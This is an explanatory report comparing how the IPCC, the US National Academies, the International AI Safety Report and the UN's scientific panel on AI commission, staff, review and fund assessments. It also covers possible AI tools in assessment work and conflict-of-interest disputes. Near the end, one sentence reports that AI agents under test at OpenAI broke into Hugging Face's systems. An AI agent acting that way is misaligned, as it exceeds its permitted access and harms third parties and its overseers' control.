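# Designing AI-assisted assessments of AI risk on the model of scientific consensus bodies

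## How consensus bodies work and where AI enters

A scientific consensus body is an organisation that convenes experts to agree on what the evidence supports and publishes the result for decision-makers. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations agencies founded in 1988. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, whose charter dates from 1863, do similar work for American federal agencies. Two such bodies now assess artificial intelligence (AI). The International AI Safety Report grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in 2025, issued its first report in July 2026.

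Governments use these bodies partly because there is more research than any ministry can read. The climate literature doubles roughly every five to six years, according to the IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a steering committee's workshop briefing that the IPCC as a body has not endorsed. If ministries tried to review the literature separately, each would reach its own verdict. With AI, the harder problem is timing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* also warns that clear evidence may arrive too late to act on. Policymakers therefore need a judgment about the incomplete evidence as well as an account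 of what researchers have settled.

That judgment separates an assessment from a literature review. *Introduction to IPCC processes* (Ürge-Vorsatz, 2026) sets out a progression: a review analyses and summarises papers, a synthesis integrates them to make them more useful, and an assessment adds expert judgment to inform policy on a complex question. For example, several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. A reviewer need only report those tests accurately, but an assessor also has to judge how far failing to rule out that risk is evidence of danger, and how sure anyone can be.

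### The ten steps of an IPCC report

The IPCC's members are 195 governments, which make all the major decisions. For each cycle of about seven years, they elect a Bureau of 34 people to lead the scientific work. Three working groups, on the physical science, impacts and cutting emissions, produce the main reports. Each group has two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and a technical support unit of about a dozen staff. A report takes three to four years and goes through ten steps.

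1. **Scoping.** Governments, observer organisations and Bureau members nominate experts for a scoping meeting, and the working groups' leaders choose among them. For the current, seventh cycle 240 people attended. They drafted chapter titles with indicative points under each.
2. **Agreeing the outline.** The governments, meeting as the Panel, refine and adopt the outline.
3. **Nominating authors.** Governments and observers put forward five or six names for every available place.
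4. **Selecting authors.** The working groups' leaders pick coordinating lead authors, who run a chapter, lead authors, who write its sections, and review editors. Authors may then enlist contributing authors for technical material.
5. **First draft and expert review.** The authors hold two week-long meetings and write a rough internal draft, then a "first-order draft". Outside experts, who volunteer and pass a screening, comment on it.
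6. **Second draft and joint review.** After a third meeting the authors produce a second-order draft and a first version of the Summary for Policymakers, the short text meant for governments. Experts and governments both comment.
7. **Final draft.** A fourth meeting deals with those comments and yields the final drafts of the report and the summary.
8. **Government review of the summary.** Governments comment once more, and the small team that drafted the summary revises it.
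9. **Approval.** The Panel accepts the full report with a yes or no and approves the summary line by line, a negotiation in which disputes over wording are common. Authors may then adjust the underlying chapters to match.
10. **Publication.** The IPCC releases the report, along with every outside comment and the authors' reply to it.

The IPCC's seventh assessment cycle has 664 authors and review editors. The sixth-cycle reports cited about 60,000 references, more than half of them in the volume on impacts, and each working group's report ran to between 2,000 and 3,000 pages. Ürge-Vorsatz counts more than 78,000, 62,000 and 59,000 review comments on the three working group reports, or about 199,000 for 782 authors. That is an average of about 250 comments per author, and the authors must answer each one by accepting it or giving a reason for rejecting it.

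Each chapter has two or three review editors from outside the writing team, who check that each comment got proper consideration and advise on contentious points. Even if a working group's report has 20 chapters, the upper end of the usual range, 59,000 comments come to nearly 3,000 per chapter. Two or three people probably could not check that many replies with equal care. The IPCC last made major changes to its procedures in 2010–2011, after an outside evaluation by the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, and another review is now due.

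Only the lead authors attach calibrated language to their findings, which uses fixed terms such as "high confidence" or "likely" to express degrees of confidence and probability. They base the confidence level on how good the evidence is and how far the literature agrees.

### Three other designs

According to the National Academies' *Our Study Process*, a study starts with a sponsor, who works with staff to write a "statement of task", the list of questions the study must answer. An internal board must approve it. After that, the sponsor has no control over the study. The committee gathers evidence mostly in public, deliberates in private, and sends its draft to reviewers whose names it does not learn until publication. The National Academies' *Principles and practices that guide our work* give an internal Office of Peer Review the final say.

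The International AI Safety Report concentrates authority in its chair, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. Rules written for the first edition, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), let the chair decide the scope, choose the writers and settle the final wording. Governments take part through an advisory panel, which Bengio and colleagues say includes nominees from 29 nations, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

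The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up the UN panel. The resolution calls for 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation. Over 2,600 people applied, according to the UN's *FAQ*, and the Assembly appointed the 40 in February 2026. The members elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs, so Bengio now helps lead both of the international AI assessments.

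| Body | Who commissions | Who appoints | Who writes | Who reviews | Who signs off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Member governments | Working groups' leaders, from nominations | Lead authors, chapter by chapter | Outside experts, then experts and governments; review editors check the replies | Governments, line by line for the summary |
| National Academies study | A sponsor, usually a federal agency | President of the National Academy of Sciences, after internal vetting and public comment | A volunteer committee | Anonymous outside experts; one or two monitors check the replies | Every committee member, then the Office of Peer Review |
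| International AI Safety Report | Governments at the Bletchley summit; the UK engaged the chair | The chair picks writers; governments and international organisations nominate advisers | A team of over 30 under the chair | Subject experts, then the advisory panel, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups | The chair |
| UN scientific panel on AI | UN General Assembly | The Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The 40 members | The members; outside experts informally | The panel, without UN approval |

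The designs differ most in who can change the text at the final stage. Governments can do so at the IPCC, but sponsors of a National Academies study may not even suggest changes. Advisers to the AI Safety Report can object, but under the 2024 rules the chair decided, and advisers who still disagreed could have their view noted in a footnote or appendix. Governments exert their formal influence on the UN panel earlier, by voting on its members.

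The UN panel also has the fewest formal review requirements. The resolution commits members to drafting and reviewing and allows informal consultation with outsiders, but it requires no external review and no equivalent of a review editor. The AI Safety Report has many outside reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which make products it assesses. Its writers consider the comments and incorporate them "where appropriate", but the published description of the process doesn't assign anyone outside the team to check that they do.

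### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

Which of these designs is best depends on what an assessment has to achieve. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) uses a thought experiment to introduce three requirements. When one scientist advises one official, the main danger is that the scientist answers a question the official does not have, so the advice must be relevant, which the paper calls "salience". If a second scientist disagrees with the first, the official must decide whom to believe, so the advice also needs credibility, which means meeting standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy. If a second official with different interests joins, the process also needs legitimacy, because each official will want to know whether it was fair and took their concerns into account.

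Each audience judges credibility, relevance and legitimacy for itself, so a document can pass with one group and fail with another. Officials who cannot check the science judge credibility by who took part and which organisation was in charge. Cash and colleagues also argue that an assessment must meet a minimum standard on each, and that doing well on two does not make up for failing the third. Their example of failed relevance is the Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s. It addressed questions of little interest to the parties to the biodiversity treaty, and its intended readers largely ignored it. The early IPCC put most of its effort into credibility, through peer review and careful vetting of participants, but participants from developing countries challenged its legitimacy because it included so few of their scientists and perspectives.

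Efforts to pass one test can make another harder to pass. Involving officials helps experts ask useful questions and lowers the risk that the work will be irrelevant, but it can also make the findings look political and so less credible. Wider participation may add both knowledge and fairness, or it may reframe the problem so much that some of the intended readers no longer recognise it as theirs. The framework is based on a literature review, workshops and comparative case studies of water management, climate forecasting, agricultural research and fisheries. Nobody has measured the thresholds, and Cash and colleagues say they have no formula for balancing the tests. The framework is useful for identifying how an assessment can fail, but it gives little guidance on how much credibility to give up for a given gain in legitimacy.

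One practical lesson is to involve different people at different stages. The US National Assessment of Climate Change brought in regional stakeholders to set the agenda and left the later analysis to a narrower group of experts. The National Academies similarly negotiate the questions with the sponsor and then exclude the sponsor. The IPCC brings governments back at the end to approve the summary line by line, which gives them a reason to treat it as their own but also makes critics more likely to suspect the wording.

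The same conflict has already arisen over the UN panel. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended letting an advisory council amend the annual report by two-thirds vote, to win political support. The General Assembly's resolution includes no such step. Its absence should help the panel's credibility, but within days of the first report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had not shown how it secures its independence. A rule against government edits gives an audience only part of the evidence it needs to see that a panel is independent.

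### What the AI tools are, and where they fit

A language model is an AI system that reads and writes text. Developers train it on very large collections of text to predict what comes next, and then train it further to follow instructions. It writes an answer piece by piece, usually choosing each piece with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. It can also produce "hallucinations", which are false statements written as fluently and confidently as true ones. To reduce them, engineers often have the model retrieve passages from a collection of documents and answer from those, with citations that a person can check.

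An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a sequence of actions. The model writes a command, such as a database search, and ordinary software runs it and returns the result. The model then decides what to do next, and the process repeats until the task is finished. This allows long pieces of work, but mistakes can build on one another. If each of 20 steps independently has a 95% chance of being right, all 20 will be right only about 36% of the time, unless the agent or a person catches the errors along the way.

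Two simpler tools also matter for assessments. A classifier sorts documents into categories after training on thousands of human-labelled examples. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so it can find related papers even when they use different terms or languages.

Search is the most obvious use for AI tools. The IPCC workshop paper describes classifiers that could filter more than 50,000 records for relevance. The key measure is recall, the share of relevant items that a search or screen finds, because authors cannot assess papers they never see. AI search could bring in more non-English work, which the IPCC now cites very little. It could also exclude more of that work, since the training data come mostly from the Global North. Someone might also write papers specifically to fool the screening.

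In the next stage, drafting, a language model can summarise a table, translate an abstract or write a whole section, though the IPCC's guidance for its current report on cities forbids authors to use AI for assessment text. Using a model to assign confidence ratings raises a separate concern, because the judgment itself would then come from the model. The workshop paper cites research in which general-purpose models tended to be overconfident.

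In review, AI could sort comments by topic, group duplicates and flag replies that don't address the comment. With 199,000 comments in a cycle, the case for such help is strong, and errors do limited harm as long as a person still reads each comment. The use of AI in deliberation, when authors or governments negotiate an agreed text, is less explored. An agent could identify which sources contradict one another on a disputed claim and show the citations for each side, but deciding what to emphasise would still depend on values.

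The workshop paper also lists things that AI "cannot do", including judging the quality of studies, resolving real scientific disagreement and assigning confidence levels. It attributes these limits to the systems' architecture and says incremental improvement will not remove them, which is too strong a claim. One entry, for example, says that models cannot reason about novel situations. In the same month, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems had reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, and the Olympiad sets new problems every year. Claims like this need to be tested, and retested as models change. Other entries have little to do with ability. Someone has to choose the questions, make the value judgments and answer to governments for the result, and greater capability does not make a model accountable.

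A more immediate worry, raised in the same paper as a question for the workshop, is that tired authors will accept AI output by default because there is so much of it. A provenance record, which links each statement to its sources and to every person or tool that shaped it, would let others see where this had happened, but it would not give the authors more time to check.

Communication is the only stage where people have started using AI without anyone's permission. Some readers already use language models to interpret IPCC reports. The IPCC's copyright terms allow others to reproduce only short excerpts and a few figures, all unaltered, but chatbots paraphrase. Governments may spend hours in plenary choosing between "likely" and "very likely", and a reader who asks a chatbot for a summary may never learn which they chose.

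## Setting the mandate, the timetable and the funding

The best-known way for governments to influence an assessment is to bargain over the text of its summary, which happens at the end. The assessment's scope, deadline and funding have to be settled long before then, and anyone who can hold up one of those decisions has some power over the result. The clearest recent example is the IPCC's seventh cycle, which began in July 2023. Its authors are well into drafting the three working group reports, and governments still have not agreed when the reports should come out.

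### Six sessions without a timetable

In the two previous cycles, governments agreed the timetable with little difficulty, according to IISD, a research institute whose reporters follow UN environmental negotiations. This time, they decided in Istanbul in January 2024 to publish the closing synthesis report in 2029, but set no dates for the three reports it will draw together. They also set no dates at sessions in Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima, Bangkok and Addis Ababa. After Hangzhou and Lima, work continued without a final deadline.

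The dispute is about the second "global stocktake", the five-yearly review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement. It ends at the COP33 climate summit in late 2028, and its technical phase ends that June. The IPCC works in seven-year cycles, so its reports do not regularly coincide with the stocktakes. According to *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), governments noticed this as early as 2017. An IPCC task group considered shortening the cycle to five years, lengthening it to ten with an update halfway, or keeping it at seven and writing special reports for the stocktake. It could not agree on any of these options.

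Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, reports that many developed countries, small island states and least developed countries want all three IPCC reports finished in 2028. The Paris Agreement's global stocktake is meant to guide the next national emissions targets and decisions on climate finance, so a report that arrives a year late will be too late to inform them. One expert told Keating (2026), in *Q&A*, that failing to align the reports with the stocktake would be a "major historical break" and would weaken the Paris Agreement.

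India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have argued most strongly for later dates, with support from China. India told the Addis Ababa session that it was concerned about whether scientists from developing countries could take part properly, and that the IPCC exists to inform the world about warming in general, not to serve one review process. Saudi Arabia objected to crowded approval sessions and overlapping reviews, which small government teams struggle to handle. Russia wanted more time for authors and reviewers, and thought there was little risk that authors would leave or the literature would become outdated. Kenya said any schedule should allow developing countries to participate. Earlier, in Bangkok, India had also said that aligning this cycle with the stocktake would not help the next cycle align with the following stocktake.

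Some of the poorest and most exposed countries want the early dates, so neither camp can claim to speak for the developing world. Some negotiators also doubt that the arguments for delay are sincere. The Jakarta Post's *UN climate experts hold tense Bangkok meet* (2026) quotes an official from a developed country who called some of them "quite obviously quibbling". Oil exporters have an interest in a stocktake with less fresh evidence, but the complaint about workload can still be valid, because a ministry with two climate specialists would find it very hard to review two 2,000-page drafts in the same few months.

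By the fifth day in Addis Ababa, in October 2026, negotiators had cut seven proposals to four.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Cutting emissions | All three out before COP33? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | Yes |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | No |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | No |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | Yes |

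The IPCC selected its authors in August 2025. Counting from then, the last report would take just over three years under option 1 and just under four under option 3. An IPCC report normally takes three to four years, so the time needed for good science is not a reason to prefer either option. The choice is between giving people more time to take part and making the result more useful. None of the four options would deliver the second and third reports before the stocktake's technical phase closes, so even those who wanted the faster timetable had already lost part of what they wanted.

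Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, suspended the session that Friday. He had said in April that publication by the end of 2028 would be possible only if governments chose a timetable before the end of 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa session. In December the governments put the question off again, to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. If Skea was right, those that wanted later dates for the second and third reports have got their way without persuading the others. When a body decides by consensus, a failure to agree favours the members who want delay.

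### How the budget became a bargaining tool

The timetable determines how many meetings the IPCC must pay for in a given year, so a government can object to a budget because it assumes a particular schedule. Saudi Arabia warned in Bangkok that putting off the timetable could leave the budget without approval. Minutes published by the IPCC (2026) show that co-chairs of two working groups had already asked whether they could go on planning an authors' meeting for early 2027 and whether they would have access to the money.

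Their concern was reasonable, because the IPCC's secretariat cannot spend money it already holds unless governments have agreed a budget. Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate and contributing author, explained that without one there would be no funds for the secretariat's daily work or for authors and governments to meet in person. After Addis Ababa, the IPCC had no budget for 2027. *We will keep working* (Schleussner, 2026) archives an open letter from scientists working on the seventh report, along with its signatories. Even with their goodwill, the work still needs money for flights and meeting rooms.

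Governments reconvened online for three days at the start of December and agreed a partial budget for 2027. Skea called the budget a "severe compromise" to avoid a financial "precipice", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting. The IPCC was more positive in its press release, announcing that work could continue on every planned report. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the physical science group, told *Le Figaro* that the release was "misleading" because the work could continue, but under very difficult conditions.

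The rescue also left many developing countries out of a budget meeting, although the dispute was partly about including them and both camps invoke that cause. More than 30 African countries had warned beforehand that unreliable electricity and internet connections, time differences and too few suitable rooms would make an online meeting hard to join. A negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten of them managed to join.

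The IPCC lacks both money and permission to spend it. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) says that spending has exceeded contributions for several years and that the IPCC's trust fund will run out by 2028 at the present rate. Its reporters had access to the closed talks at the Bangkok session. The cheapest remedies are to run fewer activities and hold more meetings online, but both would make participation worse.

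American policy has added to the shortage. In February 2025 the Taipei Times (2025) noted media reports that Washington would send no delegation to Hangzhou. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC and dozens of other international organisations, and by March Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) described the budget as under significant pressure as a result. As of December 2026, the US government has pulled out, but it is less clear whether the country is still legally a member. Any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization can belong to the IPCC, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin still counted 195 member countries in March. American scientists can still take part because observer organisations can nominate them, and an American, Ko Barrett, was the IPCC's interim secretary shortly before the Addis Ababa session.

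### Scope, agendas and minutes

Governments also use the outline of a report to keep subjects out of it. In Lima they argued over whether a report on methods for counting carbon removal should have a volume on removing carbon dioxide directly from bodies of water. Some doubted that the techniques were effective, legal or safe for the environment. The compromise on the outline depended on a promise to hold an expert meeting on the subject. Governments made this choice before any author had assessed the evidence on how mature the techniques were, though it may have been a sensible way to treat an immature technology.

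In Bangkok the argument extended to progress reports, which did not need approval. Saudi Arabia, supported by India, asked the physical science group to delete the proceedings of a workshop on tipping points (thresholds beyond which parts of the climate system change abruptly) from its progress report. Skea replied that progress reports are only for information and that deletion would reduce transparency. The Panel moved on without formally taking note of the report.

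The agenda took up much of the first day. Skea had left the timetable off because he saw no sign that governments would change their positions. Several refused to approve an agenda without it, and the timetable was back on by the afternoon. Only 106 member countries had come to Bangkok. Some with small budgets had stayed away because they expected no talks on the timetable, and other countries' delegates had arrived without instructions to negotiate. The governments that forced the item onto the agenda therefore had little chance of settling it.

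They also failed to approve the minutes of the three previous sessions. Germany and France wanted the minutes to show which country had said what. Saudi Arabia opposed giving even the number of speakers on each side, and India argued that numbers do not matter when a decision needs consensus. But without names or numbers, outsiders who read only the official minutes cannot tell whether two governments or sixty blocked a decision.

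These disputes have also slowed work on rules for AI. The IPCC's Bureau had chosen AI as one of twelve topics for the overdue review of the IPCC's procedures. Belgium and India, which were on opposite sides of most arguments that week, both asked for guidelines on using it. Iraq thought AI could save a great deal of time, while Russia wanted to stop authors from treating it as an authoritative source. These positions do not look hard to reconcile, but governments could not agree on how broad the review should be or when it should end, so they postponed all twelve topics. The IPCC's legal officer had advised that the IPCC could deal with AI through guidance or a change in practice, without amending its rules. The working groups' technical staff are preparing such guidance for the report on cities.

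### When the sponsor sets the question

At the National Academies, the pressure comes from the sponsors, which pay for most studies. A sponsor cannot alter the findings, but it helps write the statement of task, so it can ask a narrow question. An agency might commission a study on how to measure a pollutant and leave out whether its own limits on that pollutant are strict enough. The academies' internal board can refuse a loaded question, but it can do less about a question that no sponsor asks.

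In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, had picked its five authors, all known for disputing mainstream views of how serious climate change is. They argued that warming caused by carbon dioxide appears to do less economic damage than commonly believed. The Environmental Protection Agency drew on their work in proposing to revoke its 2009 "endangerment finding". That finding, a formal judgment that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare, was the basis for federal climate regulation.

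Two advocacy groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued in August. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires outside groups that advise the government to have a balanced membership and to work in the open, and the lawsuit argued that the five authors met neither requirement. The department disbanded the authors' group in September. In January 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that the department had broken the law. The case was about how the department formed and ran the group, so the judge did not have to decide whether the group's climate science was right.

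The National Academies started and funded the study themselves, without a request from any agency. They announced it in early August 2025 and published it on September 17, in time for the Environmental Protection Agency's public consultation. The committee concluded that the agency's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare had been accurate, and that the evidence for it had since become stronger. The study took about six weeks, while an academies study usually takes more than a year. This speed was possible partly because the committee was updating a well-studied question, an advantage that a committee on AI risk would seldom have.

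James Comer, the Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, opened an inquiry in September into the academies' decision to undertake the study, and accused them of partisanship. The academies had paid for the study themselves, which freed them from a sponsor but also meant that they alone had chosen its question and timing. When the government sponsors a study, they can at least point out that the government asked for it. An assessment body that wants the freedom to start its own studies should write down in advance what justifies one, such as a pending government decision that relies on disputed evidence. Critics would find it harder to portray a study begun under a standing rule as a partisan reaction.

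### Choices for a body on AI risk

A body that assesses AI risk could belong to governments, as the IPCC does, or to its experts. Government ownership gives ministries a reason to accept the findings and gives poorer countries a seat that does not depend on an invitation. It also lets a few members stall the body's work. That danger may be greater for AI than for climate, because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, and either government might see an unwelcome finding as a threat to its industry.

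Independence also has drawbacks. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes how governments argued over the UN panel. Developing countries wanted a limited channel through which governments could guide its administration, and a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke was a party to these talks, but his account shows why a rule that some delegations see as protecting science can look to others like a way of leaving decisions to experts from countries that already dominate the field. Disputes over who sits on the panel arise from the same concern.

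The most promising arrangement is to let governments propose questions during a fixed early period and have the experts publish a reason for accepting or declining each one. After that, no government could change the scope. This gives up some of the loyalty that the IPCC earns by letting governments approve its summaries, but it prevents a government from removing a subject after seeing where the evidence points. The experts would also need published rules before they began, because critics could easily accuse them of choosing rules that suited them if they wrote their own partway through the work. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the UN panel, so they passed a vague resolution that did not specify how the panel should decide its procedures.

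A fixed schedule would take away the power that delay gave to some governments in the IPCC. The UN panel already has one, since its mandate requires a report every year. But short deadlines favour experts with paid assistants and governments with large technical ministries, which was the core of the Indian and Kenyan complaint. A body can reduce this advantage by announcing review periods a year ahead and keeping them clear of major negotiations. Frequent publication also leaves less reason to fight over any one date, because a topic that misses an annual report waits one year, while a topic that misses an IPCC cycle may wait seven. However, Oweke notes that the long cycles of the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart allow extensive review of drafts, and that the UN panel's short briefs between annual reports will get less of it.

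Annual budgets let funders check that a body is doing its job, and poorer members can use the yearly debate to ask for travel money or translation. But members can also use each budget to reopen other disputes. Multi-year funding protects the work from that, though members who join later or change their minds may resent paying for plans they didn't help make or no longer support. The source of the money matters as much as its duration. Most governments wanted the UN panel to be free of influence from large technology companies, so company donations would undermine it even if donors asked for nothing in return. Relying mainly on one rich government would raise a similar suspicion, and would leave the body short of money if that government withdrew.

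One safeguard is a rule that last year's budget carries over whenever members fail to agree on a new one. The IPCC came close to halting some of its activities partly because it lacked authority to spend the money it had. A carry-over rule would have solved that problem, though it would not have refilled the trust fund. The rule also weakens the bargaining position of members with a real grievance about the body's spending, so it should probably lapse after a year or two.

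Requiring consensus on procedure protects small states, which can otherwise lose every vote to a large bloc. In Bangkok, Saudi Arabia and India wanted the IPCC to require consensus for all decisions, including procedural ones. The Netherlands objected that this would make decisions harder to reach. The IPCC's rules already tell members to do their utmost to find consensus, but they allow votes on procedural questions, though the Panel has been reluctant to hold them. Members may have good reason to hold back, because a government that loses a vote on the timetable can still refuse to cooperate when the summary comes up for approval, or stop contributing funds.

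An AI body with government members could require a two-thirds majority for dates, agendas and budgets, and vote only after a set period of negotiation. It should publish how each government voted. Outvoted members would have some reason to call the process unfair, and they could say so in a statement attached to the decision. Under the IPCC's present practice, when governments cannot agree, those that wanted a decision lose, and the official minutes do not show how many of them there were.

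## Choosing the experts and declaring conflicts of interest

After governments have settled an assessment's questions and budget, someone has to choose the experts who will answer the questions. This is especially hard for AI because many of the people who know most about the leading systems work for the companies that sell them.

### How the IPCC and the National Academies choose

The IPCC's current cycle has 664 places and had five or six nominees for each, so it must have drawn between 3,300 and 4,000 nominations. Each nomination consists of a form and a two-page CV, according to the IPCC workshop briefing, and the working groups' leaders sort through the nominations in spreadsheets. Under the IPCC's procedures, they are supposed to look for a range of scientific views, a spread of regions, a mix of new and experienced authors, and a balance of men and women. A chapter has 10 to 20 authors,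 so the leaders can balance the team even if no single author is neutral.

Governments make most of the nominations, and a ministry can leave out scientists whose work embarrasses it. Observer organisations can nominate those scientists instead. The working groups' leaders can also reject any nominee, so a government gains little by nominating only loyalists.

The National Academies post the names and short biographies of a provisional committee's members for public comment, and each member fills in a confidential form about jobs, investments, research funding and public statements. At the first meeting, the members discuss these ties and leanings in private. The Academies can still change the membership after that. Federal law bars them from keeping a member who has a relevant conflict of interest, unless they decide that the conflict is unavoidable and promptly make it public.

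### Why a strong opinion is not a conflict of interest

Bias is a systematic leaning in someone's judgment, whatever its cause, and a conflict of interest is a tie that could cause it. The academies define a conflict of interest as an interest, usually financial, that could significantly impair a person's objectivity or give someone an unfair competitive advantage. The IPCC adopted a very similar definition in 2011, after the InterAcademy Council called for a conflict-of-interest policy. Neither body has to prove that a tie has changed someone's judgment to treat it as a conflict.

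A point of view is a position on the subject itself. A researcher who has argued for ten years that advanced AI could escape human control has one, and so does a researcher who thinks such warnings distract from the harm that existing systems do. A committee that excluded both would lose much of the available expertise, so it does better to appoint both and have them argue over the evidence.

A committee has to remove a member who has a conflict of interest or limit what that member does. It can't offset one conflict with another, because adding a Google employee to balance an OpenAI employee gives it two members whose employers might both gain from weaker regulation. All the members may also share an assumption that none of them has noticed, perhaps because they trained in the same field. A disclosure form won't reveal this, so the committee needs reviewers from other fields.

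Professional interests and opinions can be hard to separate in practice. Researchers whose grants depend on funders' concern about catastrophe have a professional interest in that concern as well as an opinion about it. The IPCC's policy covers professional interests if they are significant and relevant, which leaves much to the judgment of whoever applies it.

### The crops committee

In 2016 the National Academies published a report on genetically engineered crops, which found no substantiated evidence that foods from these crops were less safe than foods from conventional ones. *Conflicts of interest among committee members in the National Academies' genetically engineered crop study* (Krimsky and Schwab, 2017) found that six of the 20 committee members had at least one financial tie, such as a patent or research money from industry, that Krimsky and Schwab considered reportable. The academies'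 report disclosed none of these ties. Krimsky and Schwab also described financial links between the industry and the academies themselves.

The academies replied that every member had complied with their policy, and that the critics were unfairly substituting their own idea of a conflict. The two sides were using different definitions. The academies' policy at the time counted only current interests, while many journals ask authors about the previous few years. A journal editor could therefore see a conflict in a research grant that ended a year before the study began, even though the academies' policy didn't count it.

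The study does not show that the six members influenced the conclusions, and was not designed to. Schwab worked for Food & Water Watch, an advocacy group critical of genetically engineered crops, so the critics had their own point of view. But their count came from public records that anyone could check. The academies could have published the same ties in 2016 and explained why they did not consider them disqualifying. Instead, they kept the forms confidential, so readers first learned about the ties from critics.

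### How the UN chose its panel

The UN took applications for its AI panel for five weeks in autumn 2025. The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* described the post as unpaid and asked for an application form and a CV of up to three pages, both in English. About 65 people applied for each place, from more than 140 countries in total. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General*, three UN bodies reviewed the applicants: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Staff from all three now serve in the panel's secretariat, though the UN says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work.

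The General Assembly approved the Secretary-General's list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions and only the United States and Paraguay against. Many American allies voted in favour, as did Russia and China, the Inquirer reported. The American delegate objected to the panel's existence more than to its members, calling the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate.

Ukraine abstained because of an expert nominated by Russia. According to the UN's meeting summary, Ukraine's delegate said the expert had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank, which raised a serious concern about a conflict of interest. The expert, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank and chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission. Because the Assembly voted on all 40 names together, Ukraine could not reject him without withholding support from the other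 39. Separate votes would have solved that problem, but they would also have let large blocs of countries remove experts whose findings they feared.

The rules on declaring interests changed during the negotiations. A draft circulated in June (UN, 2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts, but it covered "actual, potential and perceived" ones. The draft of 24 June (UN, 2025) made disclosure compulsory and dropped those three adjectives. The UN General Assembly kept that version and required members to go on disclosing conflicts after their appointment. It did not say who should judge the disclosures, when a member should step aside, or whether the public should see any of the disclosures.

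The UN's *Panel Members* lists four people from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce, a tenth of the panel. Tony Oweke noted for the Council on Foreign Relations that each of the four works mainly for an American technology company. The limit of two members per affiliation stops any one company from dominating, but it doesn't limit how many members the industry as a whole can have.

### The dispute over funding ties

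On 21 September 2026 the panel published its first short brief. It examined an incident that summer in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Four days later the British newspaper Byline Times published *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), which reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

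The headline's claim that the UN "acknowledges" conflicts is the newspaper's wording. It could mean that officials accepted that particular members had conflicts, or only that members had declared some interests. The UN says publicly that members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and that this and their service in a personal capacity help to keep the panel's advice impartial. But the panel published no declarations by individual members when it issued its first report in July, as Tucker and colleagues pointed out, so readers could not check the UN's assurance for themselves.

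Some ties of the kind Byline Times described were already public. LawZero, the non-profit Yoshua Bengio helps lead, began in 2025 with money from donors including Jaan Tallinn and the foundation Open Philanthropy. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round, in 2021. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a non-profit, a $30 million grant in 2017. An investor gains if the company's value rises, while a grant gives the donor no shares, so the two ties should not carry the same weight.

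| Tie | What the record shows | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Company employees on the panel | Four members work mainly for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce | That they soften findings about their employers or the industry |
| A state-owned bank | Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank | That he acts for the Russian state |
| The panel's own donors | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund support it; the July report gave no amounts or conditions | That donors affected the choice of topics or the findings |
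| Donors to a member's organisation | Bengio's non-profit took money from an early investor in Anthropic | That the money affects how he judges AI companies |

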